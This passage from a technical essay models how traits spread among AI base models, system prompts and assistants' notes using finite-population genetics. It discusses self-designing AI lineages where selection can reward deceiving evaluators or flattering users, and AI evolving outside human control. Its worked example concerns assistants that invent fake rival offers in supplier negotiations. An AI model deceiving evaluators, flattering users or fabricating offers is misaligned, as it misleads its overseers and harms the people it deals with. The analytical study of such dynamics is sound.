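3. If a useful trait starts with a small share p, check whether Ne × s × p exceeds 2.3. If it doesn't, use Kimura's formula, or an exact calculation if the advantage is large.
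4. If the equation predicts coexistence, use a finite model to calculate how long both strategies would last, and compare that with the period in question.
5. If useful variants arrive rarely, model each arrival as a separate random event.
6. If most of the population chooses on the same day, calculate one generation at a time instead of using a smooth curve.
7. Calculate payoffs from who actually meets whom, including copies of the same model.
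8. If the trait depends on interaction between agents, as in the naming game, simulate groups of several sizes to find where the results stop changing.

According to the second step, the infinite-population equation can be used for up to 100 generations at a tolerance of 5 points when 10,000 customers choose separately, but not for even one generation when there are only five base models.

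## Where finite-population models also fail

That rules out the infinite-population equation for five base models, but the finite-population models also have problems. Moran and Wright–Fisher models treat individuals as interchangeable, new variants as random and copying as blind, and they count time in generations of equal length. These assumptions cause little error when thousands of agents copy one another's notes, but any one of the assumptions can change the answer when there are only a handful of lineages. The models also give their answers as probabilities, which are hard to check unless the same kind of event happens many times.

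### Interchangeable lineages

In a Wright–Fisher population of five, a neutral habit that starts in one lineage takes over with probability 0.20, whichever lineage it is. Suppose instead that each new model's parent comes from one of five developers, with fixed probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. A neutral habit then takes over with probability 0.50 if it starts with the most copied developer and 0.05 if it starts with the least copied. The effective size of 3.1 gives the right speed of drift, but it doesn't capture this difference. A model can capture it by giving each developer its own probability of being copied and tracking which developers have the habit.

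Lineages can also differ in whom they displace. The standard Moran process chooses the displaced individual at random, but *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (2025) studies "replacers", variants that displace only the other kind, much as a company might aim a new assistant at its rivals' customers rather than its own. In a population of five, a single replacer with no fitness advantage takes over with probability 0.31, compared with 0.20 in the standard process.

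### Variation by design

AI developers choose which changes to make, whereas the standard models assume random mutation. AI systems have begun to choose changes too. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent rewrites its own code to produce a child agent, the child is scored on a coding benchmark, and an archive keeps the agents found so far.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, compares deliberate changes with random mutations. The study collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or altered one part of an AI system. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial. The distribution of effects had a similar overall shape in both. Spiro takes this as evidence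 that directed search finds improvements more often without changing the underlying pattern.

The 13% is a doubtful measure of how often deliberate changes succeed, because developers don't usually try to improve a finished design by removing a part. The figure also depends on how the data were collected. None of the 140 results that Spiro gathered by hand were beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted. Most of the biological distributions are reconstructions from published summaries.

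The usual calculation assumes that a new feature starts in one lineage, but developers who face the same problem may add the same feature in the same year. In Spiro's count of repeated inventions, fourteen design features, including the attention mechanism used in language models, each had three to five independent origins. Fine-tuners of one model also tend to change the same things. Among five lineages in a Moran process, a feature with a 10% advantage takes over with probability 0.24 if it starts in one lineage and 0.66 if it starts in three. A better model would give each developer a probability of making the change and let those probabilities depend on one another.

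### Programs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops random mutation altogether. The model describes AI systems that write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets:

1. Start with one program, the root of a tree.
2. Each program m proposes a successor n with probability Q(n, m). The program determines these probabilities, and people do not.
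3. People set a fitness f(m) for each program, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its successors.
4. The amount of each successor is y(n) = Σ Q(n, m) f(m) y(m), added up over its possible parents. Dividing by the total gives its share.
5. Repeat with the new generation. The tree has no loops, so no program ever reappears.

The biological model that Harris starts from allows mutations to reverse, and with a finite number of types it usually settles into a stable mix. The tree has no such stable mix. In the long run, the important quantity is a program's *lineage exponent*, the average growth factor of its descendants per generation. If Z(s) is the total amount of descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

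Suppose four of five starting programs have a fitness of 2, but all their descendants have a fitness of 1. The fifth program has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After s generations, the first four lines total 8 units and the fifth has 1.2^(s−1). The fifth line is ahead from the 13th generation and eventually takes over, because it grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation while the others stay constant. Average fitness drops from 1.8 to 1.02 in one generation, then climbs to 1.2, so the population ends up less fit than it started even though selection favored the best current programs.

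Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's. When every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent falls below the root's will shrink to a negligible share, even if it does well for a while. But fitness can still fall toward zero if each program has only one possible successor and each successor is worse than the last, because there is nothing else to select.

Two conditions limit the damage. If every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, the long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest fitness that any program can reach. When η is 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of that maximum, and average fitness may keep fluctuating. The stronger condition, *locking*, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. If locking holds and fitness has an upper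 limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest reachable fitness. Without an upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a fitness that is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving the evaluators. Under locking, both rise to their maximum. If user ratings decide which assistants get computing power, flattery could count towards fitness as a form of deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, although programs might still learn to exploit the tests. The result that both parts rise to their maximum assumes that a program can approach both maxima at once. If usefulness and deception conflict, selection maximizes only their sum.

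Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Programs don't communicate, merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, and they can't change how they design successors in response to rivals or people. A program's fitness doesn't depend on which others are running, so there are no game-theoretic interactions. All programs reproduce at the same time. Their shares change deterministically, so the model has no population size and no drift.

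Harris's model also assumes that people keep control of reproduction. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls this domestication and contrasts it with AI "going feral", where selection happens without human control. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, had already drawn that distinction. Harris's mathematics would still work if something other than people set the fitness values, but the advice about choosing them would be useless.

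There is some evidence that an agent's current performance does not reliably predict its long-run potential. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which coding agent to modify next when agents modify their own code. In two earlier systems, the correlation between an agent's own test score and the best result among its descendants was only 0.27 to 0.44. Pooling the results of an agent's descendants raised the correlation to 0.78 on one set of tasks and 0.63 on another, though part of the improvement probably comes from having more test results to average. A search guided by the pooled score produced an agent that solved 34 of 60 programming tasks, compared with 32 for the better of the earlier systems, and used less than half the computing time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system that also selects agents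 by their descendants' results.

### Developers who think ahead

In the Moran process, an individual due to change must take the strategy of the individual chosen for copying, with no step in which a company considers whether that strategy would suit it. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in the same situation, and random changes favor neither side, the long-run share of cooperators under this process cannot exceed one half. The same limit applies to the pairwise imitation rule that many simulations use. It holds even if each player would earn more by cooperating.

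Suppose four developers can each share reports of attacks on their models. A report costs 1 to prepare and brings benefits worth 4.8, split equally among the four. A developer that shares its report gets back 1.2, so it always gains 0.2 by sharing. But a developer that withholds its report receives the same benefits as those that share, without the cost, so it always earns 1 more than they do. Developers that imitate higher earners therefore tend to stop sharing. With the strongest preference for higher payoffs that Foster and colleagues tested, and rare random changes in behavior, all four developers share only about 0.25% of the time.

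Their alternative is *introspection dynamics*, in which a player compares its current payoff with what it would earn by switching if nobody else changed. Under this rule and the same strength of preference, each developer shares about 60% of the time. If a model makes companies give up a profitable habit because a rival without it earns more, it has probably left out this comparison.

Real developers can go further and anticipate how their rivals will react. Suppose a report's benefits are worth only 2 in total, so that the developer sharing it gets back 0.5. In a single round, withholding is better. But if the four deal with each other at every release, each earns 1 per release as long as all of them share. One that withholds earns 1.5 once, and nothing afterward if the others then stop sharing. Let d be the value of a payoff at the next release relative to the same payoff now. Sharing is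 worth it if

1/(1 − d) ≥ 1.5

so d must be at least one third. This is ordinary game theory, which looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The 4 is the number of players, and with no copying there is no effective population size to calculate.

*Discrete Event Population Updates* points out that evolutionary game theory does not require everyone to solve for a Nash equilibrium at the same time. That helps when modelling 10,000 customers, each too small to influence the rest, but it is a drawback when modelling three or four developers that employ people to predict one another's next release. However, a game often has several Nash equilibria. In the example, nobody sharing is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the developers will reach.

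### Release dates instead of generations

Developers release models at unequal intervals. Suppose one lineage grows by 10% with each release and releases every three months, while another grows by 15% and releases every six months. The second grows more per release, but over a year the first grows by 46% and the second by 32%. Each release is also another chance for a lineage to lose a habit, so two lineages with the same risk per release can have very different risks per year.

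The usual warning sign is that a trait's apparent advantage depends on how a generation is defined. It is safer to model each release as an event on a calendar date that changes only the lineage concerned. Growth and loss can then have monthly rates, and each release can have a separate probability.

### The long run may never arrive

Many finite models report a *stationary distribution*, the fraction of time a population spends in each state in the long run. The calculation is simple if new variants are rare. As *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) explains, the population is then almost always uniform, and fixation probabilities describe how it moves from one strategy to another. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) assumes rare variants because the full calculation quickly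 becomes intractable and the simplified one needs only one state per strategy. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) makes the same assumption to find how often altruistic enforcers of a norm would prevail over selfish types.

*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) notes that rare mutation gives its model a unique limiting distribution. The starting state eventually stops mattering, but with five lineages that can take far too long. In the earlier hawk–dove market, a lone hawk took over with probability 0.22. If a developer tries the other strategy once in ten releases, a market of doves takes about 45 releases to become a market of hawks, or 23 years at two releases a year. After two years, a market that began as all doves has only about an 8% chance of being all hawks, compared with 47% in the long run.

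The list of strategies would not stay the same for 23 years either. Developers replace models every few months, and new ones may bargain in ways the calculation did not include. The market will therefore change before it reaches the stationary distribution. For base models, it is better to start from the present market and calculate probabilities for the next two or three releases. Stationary distributions are more useful for habits in agents' notes, where thousands of generations may pass before anyone replaces the underlying model.

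### One market, one outcome

A fixation probability of 0.24 means that about 24 of every 100 similar newcomers should take over. The only market for the main base models produces few newcomers. Researchers would need to watch about 800 of them to distinguish 0.24 from the neutral 0.20 with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four newcomers a year, that would take 200 years. Running the simulation a million times doesn't help, because it measures only what the model predicts.

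Smaller steps are easier to check than a takeover of the whole market because they happen more often. Researchers can count how often a developer builds on its own previous model, how often fine-tuning removes a habit, and how many customers follow a default. The final probability is still a judgment that depends on the population model, so a range from several plausible ones shows the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places.

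### Simulating lineages one by one

A crude finite model can still show that an outcome isn't assured. In the five-program example, the fifth line always wins under Harris's equation. But if there are only five places, and a lottery weighted by fitness fills them at each release, the fifth program has a one in nine chance of filling any given place in the first release. Its line therefore disappears in that release with probability (8/9)⁵, or about 0.55. A different lottery could change that figure, but early loss remains possible as long as chance affects which programs get copied. That is enough to reject the claim that the line with the best long-run prospects must prevail, unless the developers could identify that line in advance and agreed to keep it.

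Simulating each lineage separately keeps this element of chance without the assumptions that cause the most trouble:

1. List every current lineage with its developer, users, release dates and version of the trait.
2. Move to the next event on the calendar, such as a release, a retirement or the arrival of a new developer.
3. At a release, choose the parent using that developer's own odds.
4. Decide whether the developer deliberately adds or removes the trait. If developers watch each other, let this depend on what rivals have done and are likely to do.
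5. Move customers, keeping together those who follow the same default.
6. Continue to a fixed date, repeat the run many times and record how the outcomes vary.
7. Change the uncertain inputs and see which conclusions survive.

Suppose one of five lineages flatters users, and all five developers release successors on the same day. Each developer builds on its own model with probability 0.9, and otherwise on a randomly chosen rival's. The chance that no successor flatters users is 0.1 × 0.975⁴, or about 0.09. If the developer of the flattering model also has an even chance of training the flattery out of its own successor, the chance rises to about 0.50. A Wright–Fisher population of five gives about 0.33 in both cases.

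The drawback is that someone has to supply all these probabilities, and several will be guesses. With five lineages, though, each guess concerns a particular company and a particular decision, so people who know the company can dispute it. It is much harder to argue about whether a market has an effective size of 3 or 5, because neither number describes what a particular developer is likely to do.

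## A complete estimate for an invented market of AI assistants

For a real market, most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses. An invented market makes it easier to see how the inputs combine and which guesses matter to the result.

Suppose a million assistants bargain with suppliers for 2,000 firms. They run on five base models, one from each of five developers, with shares of 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5%. Three kinds of copying go on at once:

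1. Every six months, each developer builds a new model from one of the current five.
2. Every month, firms revise their system prompts, often by borrowing another firm's wording.
3. Every hour, assistants update their notes on bargaining, often from one another's.

Some of the assistants have an exploitative habit of inventing a rival offer to push the supplier's price down. Assistants with the habit get 5% more copies than those without it, so s is 0.05. A fifth of the population has the habit at the start, so p is 0.2.

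The squared market shares add up to 0.34, so the effective number of lineages is 2.9. The takeover calculations below don't use this number, and it is close to the first effective size only by coincidence.

### One habit in three places

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* points out that every trait has its own effective size. This habit has a different effective size for each place where it could be stored.

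If the habit is in the weights, there are five places to fill at each release. Suppose the current models leave 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 successors. The variance is 1.2, so Ne is 4/1.2, or 3.3. Kimura's formula gives the chance of takeover:

(1 − e^(−2 × 3.33 × 0.05 × 0.2)) / (1 − e^(−2 × 3.33 × 0.05)) = 0.0645/0.2835 = 0.23

If the habit is in system prompts, 2,000 firms choose separately, but many borrow from the same few. With a variance of 20, Ne is 1,999/20, or about 100. If the habit is in the assistants' notes, a million instances copy one another. With a variance of 50, Ne is about 20,000.

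| Location of the habit | N | Variance in copies | Ne | Typical random change in share per generation | Chance of takeover from 20% | Chance of takeover from one carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 22 points | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| System prompts | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 4 points | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Assistants' notes | 1,000,000 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.3 points | nearly 1 | 0.002 |

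Selection initially adds about 0.8 points per generation in every row, which is far smaller than the random changes in the weights but larger than those in the notes. A neutral habit would take over with probability 0.20 in all three places, and the advantage barely changes that probability in the weights.

The last column reverses the order. A fifth of the population is one model, 400 firms or 200,000 assistants, and a habit with 200,000 carriers is past the stage when it is most likely to die out. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a habit with a single carrier takes over, when selection is effective, as about 2sNe/N, which is 0.005 for prompts and 0.002 for notes. A new habit is therefore far more likely to take over if it first appears in a base model than in one assistant's notes.

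The starting share has to use the same unit as N. One model in five is 20% of the models, but it could serve 50% of the assistants or only 5%. Entering those user shares in the formula would give 0.54 or 0.06 instead of 0.23. User shares matter for the weights only if developers prefer to build on popular models. In that case, the formula must also allow some models to be more likely to be copied than others.

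Formulas from animal genetics can also cause an error. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* writes Kimura's formula with a factor c, the number of gene copies per individual. For AI models, c is 1. Using 2, as for animals, would raise the figure for prompts from 0.86 to 0.98.

### How long the takeover takes

The replicator equation predicts that the habit will take over at the same speed in all three places, reaching half the population after 28 generations and 99% after 120.

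This describes the notes well. The habit reaches half the assistants in a little over a day and 99% of them in five days.

For the prompts, 120 generations take ten years. By then, developers will have replaced the underlying models twenty times, and suppliers will probably have learned to ask for proof of the rival offer. The 0.86 is correct only if the advantage stays at 5% for years, so a forecast for the next two years is more useful. Under the replicator equation, about 45% of firms would have the habit after two years, but random copying could easily move that share by 20 percentage points in either direction.

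The equation predicts a share of 22% for the weights after three releases. In the finite model, either all five models or none usually have the habit by then, since reaching one of those outcomes takes 3.1 releases on average, or about a year and a half.

### An exact calculation for five models

Kimura's formula is only an approximation for five models. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, explain how to get an exact answer by solving a set of linear equations. The method works for any process in which the next state depends only on the present one:

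1. List the possible numbers of models with the habit, from 0 to 5.
2. For each number, calculate the probability of every number after the next release.
3. Write the chance of takeover from each number as the average of the chances from the numbers that could follow it.
4. Set the chance to 0 for no models and 1 for five, and solve the four remaining equations.

For the second step, suppose a weighted lottery picks one model to get three successors and two others to get one each, with weights that give models with the habit about 5% more successors on average. If one model has the habit before a release, there is a 0.21 chance that three models have it afterwards, a 0.41 chance that one does and a 0.38 chance that none do. The equations give a 0.64 chance of takeover starting from three models and 0.227 starting from one, compared with 0.228 from Kimura's formula for one model.

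The agreement supports the formula but not the input pattern of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which comes from a single release. However, the answer depends little on that pattern. The chance would be 0.21 if one model supplied all five successors every time, and 0.29 if the pattern were always 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

Developers might also stagger their releases. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, study populations that replace a fixed fraction ρ of their members at a time and find that Ne is N/(2 − ρ). If two of the five models are replaced at a time and a fitness-weighted lottery picks each new parent, Ne is about 3.1 and the chance of takeover is 0.22.

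For the larger populations, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* checks Kimura's formula using a single carrier with a 10% advantage in a population of 1,000. In a standard Wright–Fisher population, the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.1813, and the exact answer is 0.1761. When the variance in offspring is five times the mean, the formula gives 0.0392, the same as a separate calculation that models the carrier's descendants as a branching process. The figures for prompts and notes therefore depend much more on the assumed variances than on the formula.

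For the prompts, the variance is the first number to measure. Halving it from 20 to 10 raises the chance of takeover from 0.86 to 0.98, and doubling it to 40 lowers the chance to 0.64.

The habit could also change the size of the market, for example by driving suppliers away. Joshi and colleagues extend Kimura's formula to traits that change population size. Suppose the effective size for prompts falls in proportion to the habit's share, from 100 when nobody has it to 50 when everybody does. The chance of takeover is then 0.83, which hardly changes the estimate. This is because the population shrinks substantially only once the habit is common, and Joshi and colleagues found that changes in population size matter most while a trait is still rare.

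### Adding a shared update

Now suppose all the bargaining takes place on one online marketplace. A monthly software update changes how well the invented rival offer works for every carrier at once. Each month, the advantage is either 15% or −5%, with equal odds, so the average is still 5%.

In the weights, six updates occur per release and mostly average out. The chance of takeover stays at 0.23.

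Each update lasts one generation in the prompts and adds shared noise to the drift. This lowers the matching population size from 100 to 86 when a fifth of firms have the habit, and to 80 when half do. The chance of takeover falls from 0.86 to 0.82. A single Ne of about 80 would still be a reasonable summary.

In the notes, each update lasts about 720 generations. If the first month is good for the habit, every assistant has it within a couple of weeks, and if the month is bad, the habit disappears before the next update. The chance of takeover is therefore about 0.5 instead of nearly 1, even though the average advantage and the variance in copies are unchanged.

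No effective size can represent this. An Ne of 33 would give a chance of 0.5 for a habit that starts with 20% of the assistants. For a habit that starts with 1%, it would give 0.03, but the true chance is still about 0.5, because 10,000 carriers are enough to survive the first few hours of a good month. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* treats selection that varies over time separately from constant selection and drift, which is safer here.

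### Adding sweepstakes

Suppose a trade newsletter prints one randomly chosen firm's prompt once every ten months, on average, and 60% of firms adopt it. The habit's share then jumps, as in Okada and Hallatschek's description of the Eldon–Wakeley model. A share of 20% rises to 68% with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls to 8%.

The formula for draft gives an Ne of 1/(0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6²), or about 22, and with that value Kimura's formula gives a 0.40 chance of takeover. A calculation that includes the jumps themselves gives about 0.43. The newsletter therefore halves the chance of takeover from the original 0.86, and the new Ne approximates this effect fairly well.

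The same change has little effect in the weights, where reproduction is already very uneven. If one model supplies all five successors in one release out of ten, the chance of takeover drops from 0.23 to 0.22.

The notes are a harder case if families of copies come in all sizes. Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2023), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population*, analyze a large population in which the number of offspring has a tail exponent α between 1 and 2. They prove that a single carrier with a moderate advantage s takes over with probability close to

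(αs)^(1/(α − 1))

With α = 1.5 and s = 0.05, this is 0.075², or 0.0056. In their model with a million individuals, two lines of descent take about 2,300 generations to meet, so the coalescent effective size is about 2,300. Entering that in 2sNe/N gives 0.0002, which is too low by a factor of about 25. To get 0.0056 from the formula, Ne would have to be 56,000, so no single Ne fits both results.

A variance of 50 would not reveal the problem, because one hour of copying in such a population would often show a variance of about that size even though the long-run average is over 400. The tail matters for habits that have only just appeared, but not for a habit that starts with 200,000 carriers, which is practically certain to take over in either case.

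### Removing a developer

One developer might close and take its model off the market. If that model was the only one with the habit in its weights, the chance of takeover falls to zero. Otherwise the habit is in one of the four remaining models, and p rises to 0.25. If those four leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 successors at each release, Ne is 6 and the chance of takeover is 0.31. Someone who thought all five developers equally likely to close would estimate the chance of takeover at 0.25. That is close to the original 0.23, but it is a weighted average of zero and 0.31.

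The closure also makes two measures of Ne differ if the developer had published its model's weights, since rivals can still build on the model. The next release then has five possible parents but only four models. If the parents have 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 successors, the inbreeding effective size for that release is 6.0 and the variance effective size is 4.6. The difference disappears after that release, when the number of models is steady again.

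The effective number of lineages can stay almost the same when a developer closes. If the largest developer closes and its customers move to the other four in proportion to their size, the new shares are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Half of all assistants have changed models, but the effective number has fallen only from 2.9 to 2.8.

The closure hardly matters for prompts as long as firms keep their wording when they switch models. Its effect on notes depends on whether assistants can keep their memories when they change models. If half a million assistants lose their memories, Ne falls to about 10,000, which is still ample, but the habit could disappear at once if most of the assistants that carry it were among them.

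### What an estimate should report

- **The trait, where it is stored and who counts in N.** Waples calls it crucial, in conservation work, to define which individuals the census size includes.
- **The length of a generation in days or months**, with the expected time to takeover or loss.
- **The starting share**, in the same unit as N.
- **The effective size and its definition**, with the copy numbers behind it and the number of generations they cover.
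- **The chance of takeover beside the chance for a neutral trait.** Without the neutral 0.20, a figure of 0.23 could look like evidence of selection.
- **The range of answers from plausible inputs**, including how long shared updates last and how large the biggest families of copies get.
- **The effective number of lineages**, as a separate figure for exposure to common flaws.
- **Any event that would make the estimate obsolete**, such as the closure of a particular developer.
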